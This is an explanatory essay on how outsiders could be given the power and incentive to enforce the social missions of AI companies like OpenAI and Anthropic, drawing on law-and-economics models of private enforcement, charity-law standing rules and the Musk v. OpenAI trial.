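# Giving outsiders the power and the incentive to enforce an AI company's social mission

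## Why a company's promise to benefit humanity needs an outside enforcer

Some of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence have written a social purpose, or mission, into their governing documents. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a charity to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person) "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

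Both companies also take very large sums from investors who expect a return. In November 2026, Anthropic first sold shares to the public, 1.127 billion of them at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Critics expect the listing to test the company's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success, according to *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026). If the mission conflicts with investors' returns, someone will need to defend the mission. An outside enforcer is a person or body that does not manage the company and can hold it accountable for breaking its mission.

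Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, made the case for an outside enforcer in a March 2024 essay for *ProMarket*, a University of Chicago publication. Elon Musk had just sued OpenAI, which he had helped fund, accusing it of betraying its mission. Tallarita thought the suit was weak and used its weaknesses to ask what an enforceable social purpose would require.

### Why the board cannot police itself

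In an ordinary American company, stockholders elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive and makes the biggest decisions. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else or for a stated purpose, and in practice they owe it to the stockholders. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) explain that in Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, directors are supposed to put profit ahead of safety when the two conflict. But courts defer to directors' business judgment, so a safety-minded board has some room to favor safety.

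Being free to keep a promise does not oblige a company to keep it. To sue, a person needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Stockholders can have standing to sue directors who betray the company's interests. A member of the public can sue over an injury that a product caused, but has no standing to sue because the board neglected its promise to humanity. Tallarita writes that boards often proclaim their social responsibility, but nobody has a mechanism for holding them to it, and investors push them in the opposite direction.

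AI companies have tried to relieve that pressure by choosing other legal forms. A nonprofit has no owners and must put any surplus into its stated purpose rather than pay it out to private individuals. That suits a mission, but a nonprofit cannot sell shares, and OpenAI found that donations fell far short of the cost of its research. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that can sell shares, but its directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' financial interests. Delaware also requires them to balance both against the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects.

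This balancing requirement is weaker than it sounds. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think that directors could use the public benefit as a pretext while pursuing profit, and that the statute would barely hinder them. *AI Governance*, a commentary from the investment firm Variant, argues that Delaware checks only whether the board considered the public benefit, not how much weight it gave it, and that the public has no standing to sue. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore each put a second body, responsible for the mission, above a company that can raise capital.

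OpenAI's commercial business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation since October 2025. The foundation holds 26% of the company's shares and can appoint and remove all of its directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted these terms in an agreement with California's attorney general, who supervises charities on the public's behalf. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

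Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) whose shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. A Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), designed for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects and removes four of its seven directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing US law requires before a public share sale, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

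Structures like these can fail at their first task, which is to shield the mission from investors. AI companies need enormous funding, and Tallarita doubts that investors will supply it without asking for control rights in return. Even formal control may not be enough. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within days. If a structure does keep investors from controlling the board, its members may still grow careless or ambitious, or misread the mission, and somebody would have to notice and object. Investors can normally use votes and lawsuits to do so. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe the OpenAI and Anthropic models as leaving no one but the board in control of the board once investors lose those powers.

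A donor could try to enforce a company's mission through a contract. Musk claimed to have a "founding agreement" with OpenAI, but Tallarita doubted that any such contract existed. Even if it did, the commitment was to develop the technology for the public benefit "when applicable", which leaves the board to decide when it applies. A more careful donor could write a tighter contract. It might forbid the company to sell or license assets to for-profit firms, which would drain the mission of its resources, or to grant executives stock options, which would give them a personal interest in profit. A judge could apply these prohibitions because they cover identifiable transactions.

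No contract can specify in advance how to make the most important decisions, such as how to judge the character of the next director, whom to hire as chief executive and when to fire her, or how to weigh safety against business in a case nobody has yet imagined. A contract that tried would limit the company's ability to adapt in a fast-moving field, and courts might refuse to enforce it. Even now, much remains unsettled about how to decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for the board to make that decision. OpenAI's internal rules give the decision to the chief executive or a delegate, though the SSC can step in.

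The board keeps wide discretion, so the mission depends on who the directors are. Outsiders can hardly judge a director's character. Frazier called the choice of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Tallarita proposes that companies stop relying on character. He borrows from James Madison, who defended the separation of powers in the US Constitution by arguing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". An AI company can signal a credible commitment, a promise others can rely on because breaking it would be worse for the company than keeping it, only by giving outsiders "actionable powers and strong incentives" to enforce the mission. Companies routinely give lenders both. A bank that can call in its loan when the borrower breaks the terms has the power to enforce those terms and a reason to watch the borrower.

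### Five conditions for a credible enforcer

Tallarita's phrase covers a good deal. Taken together with his remarks on secrecy, and on insiders who leave or change their minds, it yields five conditions that an enforcer has to meet before a company need take the threat seriously:

1. The enforcer has a legal right to act.
2. The enforcer can learn of a breach.
3. The enforcer gains from acting.
4. The enforcer can obtain a remedy that matters.
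5. The company cannot remove the enforcer or buy it off.

The legal right to enforce the mission could be standing in court, a vote, a veto or a contractual right to arbitration. Without one of these, even a campaigner with conclusive proof of a breach can only publish it.

Proof is hard to get. Musk had to work from the little that was public about OpenAI and guess the rest. Tallarita wanted AI companies to disclose what listed companies disclose, including their ownership, executive pay, accounts, bylaws, major contracts and dealings with related parties. Anthropic's listing brings it much closer to that standard. But the agreement that governs its trust was still private in October 2026, as loops (2026) complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know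 how well a company is governed" when the law requires so little disclosure. Even with a full set of accounts, an outsider could not tell whether engineers had rushed a safety test.

The traditional enforcer lacks a reason to act. The fiduciary duties of a nonprofit's directors are typically enforceable only by state attorneys general, whom Tallarita describes as too busy and understaffed to police the sector. Members of the public also have little reason to sue, since each would gain only a little from a safer technology and whoever sued would bear the whole cost. An enforcer's reward could be cash, a commercial advantage over a rival, or a better reputation for a public official, but it has to exceed the trouble of fighting a very rich company.

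The right remedy depends partly on how rich the company is. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, written by Reuters reporters, put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. A $10 million penalty is less than a thousandth of one per cent of that. Musk asked for more than a fine. He wanted the court to order OpenAI to follow its mission and give up its improper profits. The timing of a remedy matters as much as its size, since a payment made years after a harmful release does not undo the release. A court order can act on the decision directly by stopping the release or replacing the directors who approved it.

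Independence is the condition that companies can most easily weaken later. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier said could protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Agreements with public officials can also weaken. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that it would not surprise him if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 terms should its structure get in the way of a share offering.

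Paying an enforcer gives it a reason to act, but an enforcer who acts for money may also take money to stop. A private litigant who settles for a large cheque has profited from the breach without repairing anything. A trustee with no financial stake is harder to buy off but has less reason to challenge the company. Any serious design has to deal with this problem, for instance by paying the enforcer only when the company changes its conduct.

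### The case for leaving the job to government

Some people doubt that a mission needs an outside enforcer, and the best evidence for their view comes from companies owned by charitable foundations, which are common in Denmark. Their boards choose their own successors and face no stockholders who could sue, so by Tallarita's reasoning they should drift. Yet McDonnell and Rozenshtein's review reports that studies generally find these companies do as well financially as comparable ones, often with less risk and more stability. There is less evidence on social performance, but it also tends to favour them. Insulating boards from outside pressure may work better than theory predicts. However, these studies mostly measure profit and stability, and doing well on those measures is weak evidence that a board would give up a great deal of profit for a mission.

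In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) question the whole idea of guardians who can override investors. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic created a deep internal conflict by raising billions from people who want profit and then letting self-appointed individuals decide how much of it to sacrifice. Stronger enforcement of the mission would worsen that conflict and might raise the cost of capital for companies that accept it.

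Even a perfectly enforced promise also leaves a company's competitors unbound. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that caution at OpenAI or Anthropic does little good if other developers are not cautious too. Public regulation can bind them all, and it has a better claim to decide what benefiting humanity means. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article from the *California Law Review*, makes this second point in criticizing Anthropic's constitution, the long document that sets out the values Claude should follow. The article argues that the more thorough such a text is, the more it seems to settle questions that ought to stay open to public debate. The same could be said of a corporate mission, because an outsider who enforces it to the letter is enforcing words that the founders chose.

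Private governance attracted attention because regulation has problems too. McDonnell and Rozenshtein write that officials know less than the companies they oversee, industry can capture regulators, research can move abroad, and governments may want the technology for military ends. They would combine regulation with private governance. Regulators could go easier on companies with stronger governance, or allow only chartered companies to develop AI, and could place one or a few government-appointed directors on each board. They worry most that an impressive private structure will lull regulators into doing too little.

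Tallarita is closer to these critics than his proposal might suggest. He considers it beyond serious doubt that government must play a crucial role, and he warns that relying on corporate self-regulation of AI "could be a fatal mistake". He thinks companies owe the public outside enforcement while policymakers work out how to act. But he calls designing an instrument that would keep a safety commitment enforceable after the people who made it have left "a very difficult challenge, perhaps insoluble even".

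He returned to the problem in November 2026 in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast episode from the legal publication *Lawfare*. He and Frazier discussed Anthropic's share filing and what would make a commitment to safety precautions last "even when in stark tension with profit". *Lawfare*'s description of the episode doesn't mention a solution or a change in his position.

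## When a threat of outside enforcement changes what a company does

Economists have studied threats like these for half a century, mostly as they apply to thieves, tax cheats and corrupt policemen. The standard model assumes that a person breaks the law when the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) builds on this model.

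For a company with a mission, it helps to split that chance in two. Let *d* be the chance that an outsider detects a breach and *q* the chance that someone then sues and wins. *L* is the loss that a successful suit imposes on the company, and *G* is what the company gains from the breach. The company keeps its promise when

*d* × *q* × *L* > *G*

Suppose a company can earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model before it finishes the safety tests that its mission requires. Outsiders have a 50% chance of finding out (*d* = 0.5). If they do, there is a 40% chance that someone sues and wins (*q* = 0.4). The company therefore has a 20% chance of having to pay, and the amount it would pay, *L*, has to exceed $2.5 billion to deter it. A judgment that took back only the $500 million profit would leave the early release worth $400 million on average.

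Somebody also has to bring the suit. An enforcer will do so when

*p* × *R* + *V* > *C*

Here *p* is the enforcer's chance of winning, *R* the reward for winning, *V* the value it expects from the outcome itself, and *C* the cost of the case. If the case costs $20 million, the chance of winning is 0.4 and the enforcer cares only about money (*V* = 0), the reward must exceed $50 million. If the reward is smaller, nobody sues, *q* falls to zero, and the company can ignore even a $2.5 billion penalty. A campaign group or competitor whose *V* exceeded $20 million would sue without a reward.

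Even when the reward is large enough, an enforcer who earns money only by catching breaches earns nothing from a company that commits none. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, an economics paper on privately paid monitors, argues that intense monitoring may not last, because enforcers foresee that strong deterrence will cut their revenue. If they stop watching, *d* falls and the breach becomes attractive again.

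### Why both sides would rather settle

If the reward rises to $100 million, the enforcer expects to win $40 million on average and spend $20 million, a net gain of $20 million. Once the enforcer has found the breach, the company expects to lose 40% of $2.5 billion, or $1 billion. Any private payment between $20 million and $1 billion therefore makes both of them better off. If they split the difference, the company pays $510 million, the enforcer drops the case and the untested model stays on the market.

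The company can foresee this settlement before it decides whether to release the model early. With a 50% chance of detection, the early release now has an expected cost of $255 million and still brings in $500 million, so the threat of enforcement no longer deters the company.

Polinsky and Shavell analyse the same problem with bribes. In their example, a $10,000 fine and an 11% chance of detection deter anyone who would gain less than $1,100 from an offence. If enforcers instead take $7,000 bribes from offenders, and extort the same sum from some innocent people by threatening to frame them, the threshold falls to $539. Raising the fine would help because the bribe rises with it, but nobody can pay more than they own. In the AI example, *L* would have to reach about $4.95 billion to deter a company that expected to split the difference.

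Bribing an official is a crime, but private parties can legally pay each other to drop a case. In *The Private Enforcement of Law*, Landes and Posner (1974) call the out-of-court settlement "a form of perfectly lawful bribery". Such a settlement does little harm in an ordinary contract dispute, where the person who takes the money is the one who suffered the breach, but someone enforcing a mission would be settling on behalf of everyone else. The nearest parallel is the class action, in which one lawyer represents a large group with small claims. Landes and Posner describe the worry that the lawyer will "sell out" the group by accepting token relief for its members and a large fee.

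### How to stop a buy-out

The company can buy out the enforcer because it could lose much more than the enforcer could win. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed closing that gap by letting a private enforcer who wins keep the whole fine and making one who loses pay the other side's legal expenses. Leaving legal expenses aside, an enforcer who could win $2.5 billion expects a net $980 million and will not settle for less. The company then pays nearly the full $1 billion it would expect to lose in court. This preserves most of the deterrent, but the company may still not repair the breach.

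Rewards on that scale also encourage weak suits. With $2.5 billion to win, a suit that costs $20 million is worth bringing whenever its chance of success is above 0.8%. Landes and Posner give a more general reason to expect too much enforcement. Because detecting offenders is expensive, a legislature can save money by setting a very high fine and catching only a few of them. But private enforcers respond to the high fine by spending more on catching offenders, which is the expense the legislature hoped to avoid.

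This "overenforcement theorem" compares private enforcers with an ideal public agency, and Landes and Posner say that it does not establish a case for preferring real public agencies. Overenforcement is also a distant worry for AI companies' missions, which hardly anyone can now enforce. Weak or invented claims are a more practical concern. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if offenders expect to pay $1,000 and innocent people expect to pay $200, breaking the law costs only $800 more than obeying it. Similarly, a company that expects to be sued however it behaves has less reason to behave well.

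The alternative is to keep the reward modest and obstruct the buy-out directly. One way is to have several independent enforcers, so that if the company pays off one, another can still sue. Garoupa and Klerman find in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* that no number of payments will protect an offender if the evidence is widespread and anyone may sue, but that competition between enforcers hardly matters if only one of them has the evidence.

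They find both patterns in early modern England, where private informers prosecuted minor offences, often for half the fine. The law forbade informers to take money for dropping a case, but the ban was largely unenforceable. Some monarchs gave one person the sole right to prosecute an offence, and these monopolists became notorious for something close to blackmail. Complaints about one of them, Sir Stephen Proctor, led James I to imprison him in the Tower of London. Where anyone could inform, well-known offenders sometimes refused to pay an informer to drop a case, because they expected the next informer to sue them anyway.

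A short list of authorised enforcers therefore offers little protection against an AI company, which could pay off three of them for about $60 million, at $20 million each. Publishing the evidence offers more protection, because any eligible enforcer can then take over a case that another has dropped.

A second approach is to require a court or an official to approve any settlement. English judges tried something similar in the thirteenth century, when crime victims could prosecute offenders themselves through a procedure called an appeal. Garoupa and Klerman report an estimate that the parties settled about 40% of these cases. In mid-century, royal judges began sending dropped cases to a jury anyway. Settlements became less common because paying the victim no longer protected the accused, but the number of appeals also fell by more than half. Victims had never received a reward for winning,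 and the judges had now taken away the payment for dropping the case. An approval rule therefore works best alongside a reward. US law combines them in the qui tam suit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf for a share of the money and needs official consent to drop the case.

The protection that court approval provides depends on how well the judge scrutinizes the settlement. By the time a settlement reaches a judge, both parties want it approved, and Landes and Posner thought courts' control over class-action lawyers was "probably rather weak". The parties might also hide part of the deal. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a secret payment is worth making unless the expected fines exceed the two sides' combined gain, which here is $980 million. If half of all secret deals came to light, the fines on the two parties would have to total almost $2 billion to deter one.

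Finally, a court could put the $2.5 billion toward the mission by funding safety research. It could also pay the enforcer a separate reward and hold any settlement to the same terms. Even a settlement would then help the people the promise was meant to protect. The enforcer would still stand to win far less than the company stands to lose, so this remedy also needs an approval rule.

The recipient must also be independent of the company. Landes and Posner describe an offender who turns himself in and collects the reward, in effect paying the fine to himself. A milder version could arise at OpenAI. If the company paid $2.5 billion to its controlling foundation, $650 million would come out of the value of the foundation's 26% stake. The other owners would lose only $1.85 billion, too little to deter the breach in the example.

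### What a vague mission does to the odds

The chance of winning a case depends heavily on how the company worded its promise. It is much easier to prove that a company made a forbidden asset sale than that releasing a model two months early failed to benefit humanity, particularly when the directors can produce minutes showing that they considered the question.

A lower chance of winning raises both the reward needed to motivate the enforcer and the loss needed to deter the company. The table keeps the other figures from the example.

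| Chance of winning | Reward needed to bring a suit | Loss needed to deter the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $50 million | $2.5 billion |
| 20% | $100 million | $5 billion |
| 10% | $200 million | $10 billion |
| 5% | $400 million | $20 billion |

If the chance of winning is 10%, the $100 million reward that justified a suit in the earlier example is worth only $10 million on average, half the cost of the case. Nobody sues, so the size of the penalty no longer affects what the company does.

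Vague wording can also encourage the wrong suits. Landes and Posner observe that almost every rule, read literally, forbids some conduct that its drafters never meant it to. Public officials leave such cases alone, but private enforcers have no reason to, and some have won large sums in antitrust suits that ran contrary to the law's purpose. An opportunist could sue an AI company for raising its prices, or for withdrawing a dangerous model that customers liked, and argue that humanity was worse off.

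More precise wording helps, but it opens loopholes. A company that has promised twelve weeks of safety testing can run poor tests for twelve weeks. Landes and Posner mention a compromise in which private enforcers can sue under a broad law only after an agency has interpreted it. An independent panel could similarly interpret a company's mission by ruling in advance on which tests a release requires. An enforcer would then have to prove only that the company had skipped a required test.

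### Harm that a penalty cannot undo

A penalty cannot take more than the company has. If a company worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's expected valuation, had a one-in-five chance of having to pay, even a penalty that took the entire company would deter only breaches worth less than $300 billion. A board that thought being first with a very powerful system was worth more than that would go ahead. And if releasing the system risked a disaster that would ruin the company, a fine afterwards would add nothing to what the company already stood to lose.

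Delay weakens the threat further. If a company discounts future costs at 15% a year, a penalty that arrives after five years of litigation counts for about half its face value, so *L* in the example would have to be about $5 billion.

These limits matter less when money can repair the damage, because a company that breaches anyway at least compensates its victims. Compensation cannot replace prevention when the harm is permanent. For example, if a company releases model weights that help someone build a biological weapon, nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them.

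Rewards can work against prevention. Landes and Posner note that an enforcer who earns more from a completed crime than from an attempt has a reason to wait for the crime. Someone who learned that a company had skipped its safety tests might earn more by suing after an accident than by raising the alarm before it. The risk that a rival enforcer will act first reduces the temptation to wait. A better design would let the enforcer seek an order before the model's release, and would pay at least as much for stopping the release as for suing over the damage.

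### Why a company would tie its own hands

No law obliges a company to reward people who sue it over its mission. A company that offers to do so is making a credible commitment. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguishes credible commitments, which parties make to each other to safeguard a relationship, from credible threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage over a rival. He associates both mainly with specialised, irreversible investments. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, argues that parties secure their agreements mainly through their own arrangements and less through the courts.

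One such arrangement is a hostage, meaning something valuable that the promiser hands over in advance and loses if it breaks its word. A company could pledge cash or shares. With a pledge, nobody has to collect from a company that cannot or will not pay. If the company forfeited the pledge automatically whenever someone detected a breach, *q* would rise from 0.4 to 1, and a pledge of just over $1 billion would deter the early release that otherwise took a $2.5 billion penalty to deter. Offering a pledge is also some evidence that the company intends to keep its promise, since the offer would be expensive for a company that planned to break it. But the holder has to be willing to keep the pledge after a real breach, and must not profit by alleging a false one.

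*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), the best-known historical study of credible commitment, examines how the English crown persuaded people to lend it money. The early Stuart kings forced their subjects to lend and then changed the terms. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 for a year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but did not repay the principal until 1628. Courts could not easily control the Stuarts, who also dismissed judges who ruled against them.

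A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to protect his reputation. North and Weingast argue that this reason fails in a crisis, because a ruler fighting for survival cares little about future loans. They conclude that a promise needs rules that the promiser cannot change alone. An AI company that believes it is about to lose a race with a competitor could likewise care little about its reputation.

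The revolution of 1688 supplied such rules. The king now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. He also knew that two kings had lost the throne. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14% to between 6% and 8% over the 1690s. Lenders evidently took some years to trust the new arrangement. North and Weingast accept that economic conditions also helped, but doubt that they can explain such a sudden change.

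By this standard, a mission that a board can rewrite, or a trust that the founders can overrule, resembles a loan to James I. But in England, the people who could punish the king for breaking his word also rewarded him for keeping it, because Parliament represented the wealthy people from whom he wanted to borrow. An AI company lacks this advantage, because its mission protects the public while its money comes from investors, who may lose money because of that mission. Any reward for binding itself will have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from customers who will pay more for a supplier they trust or from the lighter regulation that McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggested for well-governed companies.

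## Suits by donors and the public under charity law

Charity law already gives outsiders a way to enforce a nonprofit's mission. A charitable trust is property that its holders must legally use for a stated charitable purpose. California's Supreme Court held in 1953 that everything a purely charitable corporation owns is subject to such a trust, on the terms in its founding articles. OpenAI (2025) cited that rule when it asked a federal judge to dismiss Elon Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI's articles include its mission, so the hard part is finding someone with standing to sue over a breach.

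### Who may sue a charity

Traditionally, almost nobody except the state attorney general can sue to enforce a charity's mission. A private trust has named beneficiaries who can complain if a trustee misuses the money, but a charity exists for the public, so a public official acts on the public's behalf. The rule also protects charities from what California's Supreme Court called "harassing litigation". If anyone could sue, a charity might spend its donations defending every unpopular decision. Donors have given their money away, usually for a tax deduction, and on the traditional view they have no more say over it than a stranger does.

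The rule fails when the attorney general does nothing. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), a few trustees of a California college sued the majority, who were turning the college into a conventional medical school. The state's Supreme Court let them sue, partly because it doubted that the attorney general could police every charity alone, and it saw "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power". Trustees are few and already responsible for running the charity, so letting them sue would not mean letting the general public sue. The court extended standing to trustees and to anyone else with a "sufficient special interest" in the trust.

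California's Corporations Code, in section 5142, lists who may sue over a breach of a charitable trust:

- the charity itself, or a member on its behalf
- an officer of the charity
- a director of the charity
- a person with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets (a reversionary interest is a right to get the property back)
- the attorney general, or a relator, meaning a private person whom the attorney general authorises to sue

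Directors know the most about a charity, but their right to sue is useful only if one of them dissents. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026) reports that the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its company differed by only one person in May 2026. Dissenters can also lose their seats. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), California's Supreme Court let a director continue a suit she had begun before leaving the board, but a former director cannot start one. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats on OpenAI's board when Sam Altman returned as chief executive in 2023. They later testified at Musk's trial, but under this rule they could not have brought the case.

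A relator, who needs the attorney general's consent to sue, supplies the lawyers and money that a busy public office lacks. Relators get no share of the winnings under section 5142, so the arrangement suits people who already have a reason to sue.

That leaves "special interest", which *Holt* did not define. Patients of a small charitable hospital could at least argue that its closure would hurt them more than it would hurt other people. OpenAI's mission is to benefit everyone, so it is difficult to argue that any one person or group has a special interest in it.

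OpenAI's nonprofit is based in California but incorporated in Delaware, where a donor's position looks weaker. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court treated a founder's gift to a charitable corporation as an outright gift for the corporation's purposes, limited only by its certificate and bylaws. A founder who wants further conditions would be wise to write them into those documents.

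### Donors and the conditions on their gifts

A donor has the best chance of enforcing a gift with written conditions and a stated consequence for breaking them. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery to support basic research. If UCLA did not meet the conditions, the money would go to another University of California medical school. The donor sued because UCLA had taken the money without appointing anyone qualified. UCLA argued that only the attorney general could sue, but a California appeal court disagreed.

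Two years later, in *Patton v. Sherwood*, another California appeal court repeated the traditional rule that a donor without a reversionary interest cannot sue. Lawyers disagree about how to reconcile the two cases. OpenAI argues that the UCLA donor could sue only because the contract took the money away from UCLA if the university broke the terms. But the money would have gone to another medical school, not back to the donor, so the case can also support a broader right for donors to sue.

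The 2012 version of the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, expressly lets settlors, the people who create trusts, sue to enforce charitable ones. The 1959 version had expressly denied them that right. The change was meant to honour donors' reasonable expectations and improve enforcement.

However, only a gift for a specific purpose creates a trust of this kind, such as money given to a university for medical research rather than for its general purposes. Someone who donates to an AI nonprofit simply because they admire its mission may therefore have nothing to enforce. A careful donor would sign an agreement that lists the conditions, names another charity to receive the money if the nonprofit breaks them, and states that the donor can sue.

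### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk signed no such document. Between 2016 and 2020 he gave OpenAI about $38 million, including $12.7 million for its rent. That was more than a quarter of the roughly $133 million in contributions OpenAI received over the period. He left the board in February 2018. A year later OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and moved its staff and nearly all its intellectual property into it.

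Musk sued in a state court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June, the day before a hearing, and sued again in federal court that August. He and his AI company, xAI, made 26 claims, from breach of contract to racketeering. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed about half of them early on. Musk gave up his remaining contract claim in October 2025. He dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026). Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, went to the jury: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, meaning that they had unfairly kept a benefit at Musk's expense. Musk also accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, of aiding the breach.

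Musk first asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI from restructuring while the case continued. Fortune (2025) reported that at a hearing in February 2025, the judge called the dispute "billionaires vs. billionaires" and remarked that his donations were "a lot of money" to hand over "on a handshake". She refused the injunction in March. She wrote that it was a "toss-up" whether the founders' emails had created a charitable trust, and that there was evidence Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. But she offered an early trial on the trust claim because of the public interest at stake, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The whole case might not have been ready for trial until 2027 or 2028.

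The ruling encouraged OpenAI's critics. In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), Joseph Grundfest of Stanford took the judge to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan. In a footnote, she found Musk's standing sufficient at that stage because he counted as a settlor and the "modern trend" favoured settlors. Some readers thought she doubted his standing, but she doubted whether there was a trust for him to enforce.

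**California's refusal.** Musk had also asked California's attorney general to join the suit. The office declined by letter in April 2025, as Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The office wrote that Musk had not shown how joining would benefit the public, and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Two months earlier, a Musk-led investor group had offered about $97 billion for those assets. His lawyer replied that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was. Musk's application to become a relator also failed, so he had to rely on his own standing.

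OpenAI challenged Musk's standing again before trial, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected the challenge in January 2026 (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). OpenAI's narrowest argument was that Musk had never given it the money. He had used donor-advised funds, accounts whose sponsoring charity owns the money and takes the donor's advice about where to send it, and an intermediary that collected donations before OpenAI had its own tax exemption. A federal appeals court had recently rejected a donor's suit against one such fund over its fees. Gonzalez Rogers distinguished that case because Musk was suing the charity that received the money, and because the funds had followed his advice. She reasoned that ruling for OpenAI on this point would make a large share of charitable gifts harder to enforce.

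OpenAI also argued that California had never accepted the newer Restatement and still required a reversionary interest. The judge replied that California courts routinely follow the Restatement as it changes. She found that Musk had standing as a settlor, through his special interest in the trust, and under section 5142. OpenAI's Delaware incorporation did not matter because its headquarters, its charitable assets and the alleged breaches were all in California.

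Finally, OpenAI argued that Musk had donated for its general purposes. Musk testified that he had given on two conditions, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it be open source, publishing its technology for anyone to use. OpenAI replied that these were only its own public commitments, which applied to every donation. The judge thought that a donor's condition could match a charity's existing mission and still be a condition, but left it to a trial to decide whether Musk had imposed one.

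Her reasoning would help any donor who can prove a condition on the gift, even if the donor has no right to recover the money. But state courts need not follow one federal judge's view of California law, and OpenAI had cited several decisions that went the other way. If the case is appealed, OpenAI could raise standing again as a reason to uphold its victory.

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and heard more than 20 witnesses. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit structure and award up to $150 billion to the charity. His best evidence was private notes Brockman wrote in 2017. After he and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had left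 because he could not control it. The company told Axios, in *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026), that it had spent his donations "exactly as intended".

The jury heard little about whether OpenAI's technology was safe. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about it and would not let an expert witness mention human extinction. She said the trial was about an alleged breach of charitable trust, and a case about AI harming humanity might come another day. Even a victory for Musk would have enforced only the conditions he attached to his gifts. One of them, open source, might conflict with safety if a model were dangerous enough.

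**The verdict.** On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, which left the decision to the judge, who adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. She had already begun hearing evidence on remedies without the jury. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), an expert who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations had been testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted to announce the verdict.

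The jurors had stopped at the first question on their form, so they never decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI breached it, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unjustly. They also didn't consider OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", a rule that lets a court refuse to help someone who has behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI had accused Musk of trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). The claim against Microsoft failed along with the others.

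Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask the judge for permission to appeal before she dealt with the remaining claims, which include alleged antitrust violations. On 26 May, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that the appeal was in preparation. It will be difficult to win because, as Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the judge regarded the timing as a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact.

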